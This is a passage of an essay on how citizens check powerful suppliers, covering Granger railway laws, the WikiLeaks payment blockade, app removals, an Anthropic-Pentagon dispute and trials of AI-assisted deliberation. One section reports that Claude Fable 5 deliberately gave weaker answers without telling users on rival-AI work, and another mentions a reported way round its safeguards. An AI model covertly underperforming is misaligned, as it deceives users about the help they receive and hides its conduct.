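Around 1870, a farmer in the American Midwest usually had to ship his grain on whichever railway served the nearest town. Railways charged low rates between cities where they competed and high rates at stations where they didn't, so sending wheat a short distance could cost more than sending it much further. In Chicago, nine firms controlled the 14 elevators that stored the grain, and they agreed on their prices each year.

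Oliver Hudson Kelley, a clerk at the US Department of Agriculture, and several colleagues founded the Grange in 1867 as a fraternal society to bring isolated farm families together and teach better farming. Each local Grange elected a master to chair its meetings, a lecturer to plan its programme, a secretary and a treasurer. Many farmers and their wives learned to run an organisation by holding these offices. Membership reached about 850,000 in 1875. The Grange's rules kept it out of party politics, but its members campaigned through farmers' clubs and conventions.

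Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed laws to control railway rates. After the Illinois supreme court struck down the state's law in 1873, farmers helped vote out the chief justice who had written the opinion, and the legislature passed a new version the same year. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could regulate the prices of private businesses that served a public interest.

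Dependence helped produce this check. Farmers along a line had the same opponent, saw the harm in their own freight bills and could not take their business elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people may put less effort into complaining when they can easily leave.

The farmers share the credit with merchants whose towns were losing trade, a group the historian George Miller emphasised in *Railroads and the Granger Laws* (1971). Illinois passed its first Granger law before the Grange was large. Some states soon repealed or weakened their laws. In 1886 the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating rates on interstate journeys, and the next year Congress created a federal commission to regulate them. By then the Grange had lost most of its members.

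AI providers also differ from the railways in that they may supply the tools their customers would use to organise against them. The railways had no part in how farmers read contracts or planned meetings.

### From members to managers

The Grange was one of many American associations with local chapters and elected officers. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the political scientist Theda Skocpol describes how such groups brought people of different classes together and taught them to keep accounts, speak in public and run elections. The groups could also win national policies. The American Legion, a veterans' association, helped draft and pass the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for millions of veterans to study.

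From the 1960s, professionally run advocacy groups took over much of this role. Foundation grants and computerised mailing lists let a headquarters in Washington raise money without local chapters. Lawyers, researchers and lobbyists did the work, and many members did little more than send a cheque.

These members came to depend on professionals rather than a few suppliers, so the case bears on skill loss, not market concentration. The professionals were often better at noticing abuses and challenging them in court. Skocpol accepts that the new groups spoke for causes the old ones had neglected, and many of the old ones had excluded Black Americans or women. She worries that ordinary members lost a place to learn how to organise, and that the new groups mostly served better-off people.

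Skocpol's history shows that a civic organisation can keep publishing reports and filing lawsuits after its members stop practising civic skills. It can't show how much skill the members lost, because nobody tested them. It also can't isolate the effect of professional management, since Skocpol gives several other reasons for the old associations' decline, including women's move into paid work and the Vietnam War's effect on patriotic groups.

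### The WikiLeaks payment blockade

On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables. Amazon stopped hosting the WikiLeaks website on 1 December, and within about a week PayPal, MasterCard and Visa had stopped processing donations to the organisation. WikiLeaks later claimed that the payment blockade had cut its revenue by 95 percent.

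US officials said the cables endangered people named in them. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had contacted Amazon before it cut ties with WikiLeaks, but Amazon denied that this had influenced its decision and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Lieberman publicly urged other companies to cut their ties too. The payment companies cited their rules against illegal activity, although no court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime. PayPal cited a State Department letter that described WikiLeaks' conduct as illegal, but the department had sent the letter to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal.

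No known legal order required the companies to stop the payments, but officials pressured them to do so. The companies also had their own reason to give in, since one small customer was worth far less to them than good relations with the US government.

Supporters gradually found ways around the blockade. WikiLeaks began accepting bitcoin in 2011, and a new American charity, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, started collecting donations for it in December 2012. In April 2013, more than two years after the cables were in the news, Iceland's supreme court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing payments.

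### Two apps that governments wanted removed

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny's app showed voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party, United Russia. It helped people who disliked the government for different reasons vote for the same candidate, which addressed the coordination problem in Weingast's model. Apple and Google removed the app from their Russian stores on 17 September 2021, the first of three days of voting in a parliamentary election.

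The Russian government had already outlawed Navalny's organisations as extremist and accused Apple and Google of interfering in the election. The *Washington Post* reported the next year that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to remove the app or go to prison. The companies chose to remove the app under threats to their staff, and Apple told Navalny's team that it contained content illegal in Russia.

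Navalny's team published its list elsewhere, but Google also blocked some of its videos and documents, and the messaging service Telegram disabled the team's bot. United Russia kept its two-thirds majority, though nobody knows how many votes the removals changed.

On 2 October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an American app that let people report sightings of immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. The week before, a gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas, and officials said he had searched for apps that tracked agents. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, said ICEBlock was protected speech, much like apps that warn drivers about police speed traps.

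People who already had ICEBlock could keep using it, but others had no easy way to install it. It ran only on iPhones, and Apple controls which apps Americans can put on them. Google removed similar apps from its store and said it had not received a demand from the Justice Department.

Apple could have challenged the US government in court with far less danger to its staff than in Russia. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Aaron sued the government in December 2025. A developer in his position has to show that officials coerced the company rather than persuaded it. This is harder to show when the company says it had good reasons of its own.

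### Facebook's news block in Australia

On 18 February 2021, Facebook, on its own initiative, stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on its service. Parliament was about to pass a law that could make Facebook and Google pay publishers for news, because the competition authority had found that publishers were too weak to negotiate with them. Facebook argued that publishers chose to post their articles and profited from the readers it sent them.

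The block also removed posts by health departments, charities and the weather bureau during the Covid-19 pandemic. Facebook called this a mistake. In 2022, whistleblowers alleged that the removals were a deliberate negotiating tactic, which the company denied.

Facebook users could see what had happened, and knew that others could see it too. The government and Facebook reached a deal on 23 February, Parliament passed the law two days later, and news returned on 26 February. But Facebook had won changes to the law. Before applying it to a platform, the government now had to consider whether the platform already had deals with publishers.

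Australians could still visit news websites directly, so they didn't depend on Facebook for news the way farmers had depended on a railway. Public anger doesn't always bring a quick deal. In August 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news in Canada over a similar law, and the block was still in place two years later.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US defence department depended on Anthropic, whose Claude was the only AI model used for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic agreed to most uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

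In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's reasons. He wrote that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no company should dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions. In a post quoted in The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over those decisions.

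Both Anthropic and the Pentagon had a democratic argument. Anthropic refused to support surveillance that could make it dangerous to organise against a government. The Pentagon's side was that voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms of use. Congress could settle the question, but it had not legislated on the department's use of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

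On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI said its principles also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), so it is unclear how much the two companies' limits differed.

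*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had signed deals with seven companies for its classified networks by 1 May. Competition among suppliers usually protects the customer, which here was the state. Anthropic had the most leverage while it was the only supplier, and lost much of it once others were willing to replace it. Its position resembled that of group A in Weingast's game, a group that achieves nothing by challenging the leader alone.

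Some consumers took Anthropic's side. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that 295 percent more Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app on 28 February than the day before, while downloads of Claude rose 51 percent. Claude became the most popular app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). These changes over a day or two don't show what share of ChatGPT's users left for good. People could switch quickly because chatbot apps are easy to replace, but by leaving they put pressure on OpenAI, not on the Pentagon.

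The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down one of them. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

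On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. The court also held that this law didn't require hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found that fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

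Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, the government may be able to use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Providers would then have less reason to refuse a government's request, even one that citizens would want them to refuse.

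### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the only way to be sure of complying.

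The order cited national security without giving details. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could give users the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders couldn't judge the government's concern without seeing its evidence.

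The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and report any malicious activity it found to the government. The government thus gained commitments from a provider by cutting off the provider's product. Anyone who uses Claude to investigate the government has an interest in what officials count as malicious activity.

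Fable 5 came back after talks between Anthropic and officials, and users had little part in restoring it. Those outside the United States could not vote for the government that had cut them off. But users could still work with Anthropic's older models or a rival's, so a newspaper that relied on Fable 5 to read documents could have continued with a worse tool.

Earlier that week, users had been more effective against a restriction that Anthropic had chosen itself. *Grounded*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a paragraph on page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page technical report. When the model detected certain work on developing rival AI models, it would deliberately give weaker answers without telling the user. Developers found the behaviour within hours and protested publicly. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users whenever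 this happened, but it kept the restriction.

This check on a provider partly succeeded. It depended on experts who could understand a long technical document and test the product against it, much as checking the water contract depends on someone who can find the clause on page 212. The developers were also customers Anthropic wanted to keep.

### AI companies' election spending

AI companies also spend money on elections, a form of influence that doesn't require anyone to depend on their models. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, supports candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

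Gautam Mukunda reports in a Bloomberg opinion column that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. People connected to OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic backed different candidates. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed.

Mukunda argues that the spending may work even when the industry's candidate loses, because every politician now knows that opposing AI companies could bring millions of dollars into a rival's campaign. The money could therefore weaken the last step of a check without changing any voter's mind. This is plausible, but one race can't show that any politician has changed a vote out of fear. Disagreements among the companies also limit their influence, since one company may help a candidate whom another attacks.

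### Why the public could respond in some cases

| Case | Supplier's role | What people could see | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1870s | Acted for itself | Their own freight bills | Associations, elections and courts | States regulated rates |
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Gave way to official pressure, by its critics' account | Donations failing | Bitcoin, a charity and a court | Some payments resumed after one to three years |
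| Navalny app, 2021 | Obeyed the state under threat | An app missing on election day | Other copies of the list | No reversal before voting ended |
| Facebook in Australia, 2021 | Acted for itself | News missing for everyone | Parliament and news websites | News returned in eight days, after changes to the law |
| ICEBlock, 2025 | Agreed to a government demand | An app missing from the store | Existing copies and a lawsuit | The developer sued two months later |
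| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Resisted the state | Public statements by both sides | Rival chatbots and courts | Courts split |
| Fable 5's hidden limit, 2026 | Acted for itself | Weaker answers, if they tested for them | Publicity and rival models | Anthropic promised to disclose it, but kept it |
| Fable 5's suspension, 2026 | Obeyed an order | Error messages | Other models | Government lifted the order after 18 days |
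| New York primary, 2026 | Companies acted for themselves, on different sides | Campaign spending | Their votes | A supporter of AI regulation won |

Suppliers made concessions fastest when they had chosen the restriction themselves. Facebook and Anthropic could each change their own decision, and both had customers or a parliament to satisfy. When a government wanted the restriction, complaining to the supplier was less useful, and people needed a court willing to rule against officials, which Russians did not have. Even in the freer countries, courts worked too slowly to help with anything that mattered for only a few days, such as an election.

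Substitutes helped individuals carry on, but they didn't always strengthen checks on concentrated power. ChatGPT users could switch to another provider in minutes, but the Pentagon could also replace Anthropic. The farmers had no other railway, but they still won a law that also protected customers who had never campaigned for it.

Existing organisations mattered because people rarely had time to build new ones after the harm began. The Grange was six years old when Illinois farmers voted out their chief justice, and its members already knew how to run a meeting. Navalny's supporters also had an organisation, but the state had outlawed it before the election, so having one was not enough without some protection against the government.

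The public noticed most of these decisions because something disappeared. Users who get a slanted answer don't see anything missing, and the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support would have been secret. Fable 5's hidden limit is the closest case to a slanted answer, but Anthropic had disclosed it in print.

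## Trials of AI that helps citizens scrutinise and organise

AI can also strengthen checks on power. It has helped reporters find abuses in collections of documents too large for them to read, and helped small groups agree on a joint statement. It may also have helped customers win complaints against banks. Most trials measure an output, such as a better proposal, and end before anyone powerful has to respond to it.

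### Searching documents for abuses

In 2016, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* collected more than 100,000 disciplinary documents about American doctors. Machine-learning software estimated how likely each document was to involve sexual misconduct, which left reporters with about 6,000 to read. They found more than 2,400 doctors whom regulators had disciplined for sexually abusing patients, and about half still had licences.

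Language models have since made recordings searchable in a similar way. For a 2024 investigation of activists who disputed American election results, the *New York Times* transcribed more than 400 hours of leaked online meetings and used language models to find passages for reporters to check.

Neither newspaper ran a controlled trial, so it's unclear how much they would have found without the software. Reporters can at least estimate how many relevant documents such software misses by reading a random sample of those it rejects. If it rejected 94,000 documents and a sample of 1,000 contained two relevant ones, it probably missed about 190.

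Finding more suspected misconduct doesn't always lead to more consequences. Operação Serenata de Amor, a Brazilian civic project, built a program to flag suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. In early 2017, it reported to the lower house 629 claims made by 216 deputies. Some deputies repaid money, but official replies came slowly, so the project began posting the program's findings on Twitter, where anyone could ask a deputy for an explanation.

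### Explaining laws and rulings

In *Translating Legalese*, Elliott Ash and colleagues used a language model to write simple summaries of court rulings. In a survey experiment, the summaries helped people understand a ruling's main points, and people with less formal education rated them especially highly. The experiment did not test whether better understanding led anyone to challenge a ruling.

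Like BallotBot, this model worked from the right document, which general-purpose assistants often fail to find. A tool for the water contract would work best if someone had already obtained the contract.

### The Habermas Machine

Residents who agree that the contract is unfair may still disagree about what to demand. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find a statement that their members can all support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had five steps:

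1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model used each member's opinion to predict how she would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings.
4. Members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine used the criticisms to write new drafts, and members ranked those too.

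The system combines people's rankings rather than scores of how strongly they feel. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that scores could reward people who exaggerate.

In 75 of the groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and could win a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length.

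Members' own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. One person joining the majority in a group of five widens the gap by 40 points, so the average gain is roughly one such change in every five groups. Views did not converge in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

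The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority view. Minority opinions made up 29 percent of the total and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after members criticised those statements. So even if the eastern residents were outnumbered, their objections could influence the final demand.

The results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. After deliberating, 75 percent agreed that the country should try to reduce its prison population, up from 60 percent before. Views on Brexit did not change. No public body had to act on any of the statements.

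An agreed statement could give Weingast's two groups the shared standard they need. But challenging a leader burdens the challengers in a way that endorsing a statement does not, so group B would still have a reason not to join a challenge.

Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together on their own terms. It also summarises Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that treating democratic problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them. For residents, the practical danger is a statement that everyone supports because it requires nothing of anyone, such as "The city should set fair water rates", which might win the vote easily without costing the company any money.

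### AI in live discussions

Users of the Habermas Machine wrote to the system and never talked to one another. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live text discussions. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and their answers helped decide how the researchers donated $7,200.

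The larger of the two studies had 675 participants. Each group held one discussion without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised what people had said, and one with a facilitator that intervened when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but most groups agreed so closely without one that there was little room for an increase.

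Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation did not become more equal. The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the facilitator that intervened, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised, than with no facilitator.

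Parisi and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs replicating. They suggest that when a facilitator repeats one member's unusual proposal, the others start to treat it as a reference point. This would steer the group unintentionally, and satisfaction surveys would not reveal it.

### Field trials in Kirklees and Bowling Green

*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) reports a trial in Kirklees, in northern England, where two groups of residents each spent a morning in April 2026 developing proposals for local climate action. Fifteen of the residents had an AI assistant that answered questions from a collection of scientific, national and local documents, and the other 14 had no AI. Human facilitators led the discussions at every table. Where there was an assistant, they also typed in the questions and read out its answers.

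Two council climate officers and a university researcher scored the proposals without knowing which group had written them. On average, proposals from the AI group scored about 37 percent higher for overall quality. Both groups produced some highly rated ideas, but the group without AI also produced some very weak ones. The assistant seems to have helped more by preventing poor proposals than by improving the best ones.

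The assistant slowed the discussion, and the group using it wrote 18 proposals while the other group wrote 24. The first officer gave the AI group's proposals an average score of 6.72 and the other group's 5.125, so the totals were almost the same (121 and 123). Neither the average nor the total matters much to a council that funds only its favourite idea.

The evidence that AI caused the difference is also weaker than it looks. Spaiser and colleagues report that chance would rarely produce such a gap, but their calculation treats all 42 proposals as independent, although the proposals came from only six tables. The groups also met a week apart, and all three men were in the group without AI.

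Residents in both groups learned about climate solutions, and the assistant made little difference overall. Some people who used it rated their own knowledge lower afterwards. They may have become more realistic, or lost confidence in what they knew from experience. Local knowledge was useful for checking the assistant, which called the neighbourhood a suburb and then "a rural area" in the same answer.

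The consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, was much larger. According to Apolitical, nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city's residents, posted 3,940 ideas in a month and cast more than a million votes on them. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, sorted the ideas into topics. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them.

These figures cover only people who chose to take part, and there was no comparison group. Gizmodo reports that, in a survey by Jigsaw, AI was found to have saved an average of 28 working days, a benefit to the organisers. MIT Technology Review (2025) wrote that the real test is whether the government acts on the results. National institutions have been slower to experiment. According to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the US Congress has largely kept its old ways of engaging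 the public.

### Complaints, appeals and lawsuits

The best evidence that AI help can change an outcome comes from complaints about American financial companies. In *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment* (2024), Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim analysed more than 820,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Customers whose complaints appeared to be AI-assisted were more likely to obtain relief, such as a refund. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, and AI-detection software makes mistakes. But their experiments also supported the idea that AI editing makes complaints more persuasive.

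AI might help most where few people complain. The health research organisation KFF found that people insured through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed about 44 percent of the decisions that people appealed. The success rate would probably fall if many more people appealed, because those who appeal now may have stronger cases.

Some people have used AI successfully in court, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in California, had used the AI tools ChatGPT and Perplexity to overturn her eviction. But a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists hundreds of cases with citations or other material that AI had invented, many involving people without lawyers. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000,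 saying the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

Even good complaints can overload the office that receives them. Suppose an office can investigate 150 complaints a year and receives 100, of which 40 are justified. It can investigate them all and uphold those 40. If AI raises the total to 300, of which 75 are justified, and the office picks 150 at random, it will uphold only about 37, so fewer people would win even though more had complained with good reason. The office could avoid this by hiring more staff. It could also use AI to sort complaints, but residents would then depend on the office's AI too.

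### Hadshar's case for tools that improve public reasoning

Hadshar (2026) argues in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* that better tools for public reasoning could do a lot to limit concentrated power. Examples in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) include software that highlights manipulative language and software that adds context to misleading content anywhere on the internet.

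She notes that control of information has often helped people stage coups or dismantle democracies, and she expects AI to make such control more important. She argues that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, a leader would struggle to win a majority for concentrating power against those interests. Courts and legislatures would also resist more, because they respond to public opinion.

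Hadshar wrote the post in half an hour, in response to scepticism from Ben Stewart and John Bridge. She deliberately gave only the favourable case and left the opposing one to others, but she answered several likely doubts:

- **Few people may use the tools.** Some would help even if only journalists, lawyers or a few decision makers used them.
- **Governments may not cooperate.** People can build the tools without new laws or the support of AI companies, so this approach could work when others fail.
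- **A leader may be too strong for public opinion to matter.** She accepts that this could happen, but asks why people would have failed to foresee it and organise in time.

In Weingast's game, the players understand their own interests perfectly, yet in a single round the leader still gets away with wronging one group. The game suggests, in answer to her question, that better information helps most when groups are willing to act together but cannot see what is happening or what others will do. Information helps less when the leader has bought one group's support or no longer needs either group.

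Her historical argument is also open to dispute. She cites research finding that free expression and civil society usually decline first, but acknowledges that other scholars think the capture of courts or the weakening of the separation of powers comes first. If those scholars are right, people might understand an abuse but have no working court to take it to.

### Who supplies the tools

The Kirklees assistant ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and did not need a leading provider's best model. Because the researchers also chose the documents themselves, another host could run the same model with the same collection.

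The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model trained further for this task. It did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only received instructions. DeepMind has published the questions and data from the experiments, so others could try training an open-weight model in the same way. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Sensemaker, the tool used in Bowling Green, is open source, but the city's version ran on Google's Gemini, so a city that copies the code still needs a model to run it.

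Some governments now pay for models of their own. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 and made its weights, training data and methods public. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the same as the Kirklees model. Its developers reported results close to those of Llama 3.1 70B on general tests, but weaker ones in mathematics and coding. That put it more than a year behind Meta's open-weight models and further behind the best closed ones. People can use it through Public AI, a non-profit service.

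Apertus might be good enough to answer questions from a set of council documents, but the Kirklees trial did not test it. Public funding doesn't always end dependence on companies. Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION project, for example, built some of its models for South-East Asian languages on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Residents who want to check their government may distrust a model that it paid for. Open training data helps with this, because outsiders can inspect it.

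Companies and governments can use the same technology, often with more money and better data. In 2017, before ChatGPT, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by large broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million supporting the repeal, and a single college student had used automation to submit more than 7 million against it. The fake comments made it harder for officials to hear real people.

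Organisers of public consultations also have an advantage because they choose the question and the software, and decide what happens to the results. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

### Designs that keep citizens practised

A consultation can produce good recommendations while giving citizens little practice at deliberating. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) lists seven abilities that people develop by deliberating, including reasoning, listening to others and running a discussion. For each ability, it describes uses of AI that strengthen it and uses that replace it. For example, AI can translate a speaker's words so that others can answer her, or it can write her contribution for her.

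Enríquez and colleagues similarly want AI to make information easier to get without deliberating for citizens. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take so much time. This could include people who would otherwise stay away, but citizens would get less practice at deliberating.

Researchers have tested some AI designs that leave some of the work to people. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Americans with opposing views on gun control could accept or reject an AI's politer versions of their messages. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions and found the conversations better when they did. The table compares this design with others.

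| Design | What people still do | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Optional rewording | Write the message and decide whether to change it | Acceptance and perceived quality of conversation |
| Several draft statements | Rank and criticise the drafts | Approval and agreement, in the Habermas Machine experiments |
| Optional assistant at the table | Discuss, decide when to ask, and write proposals | Quality of proposals and knowledge, in Kirklees |
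| AI summary that a facilitator checks and the group revises | Decide whether it says what they meant | Proposed by Chwalisz and colleagues, who leave measurement to later work |
| Private advice to new facilitators | Run the meeting | Also proposed, without a measured effect on skill |

None of the completed tests in the table measured whether people could later do the same work without AI. The closest evidence comes from the school experiment on tutors that withhold answers. In Kirklees, 28 people attended a later workshop on turning the proposals into campaigns. Researchers could follow those campaigns to see whether residents who had used the assistant were better or worse at getting the council to act.
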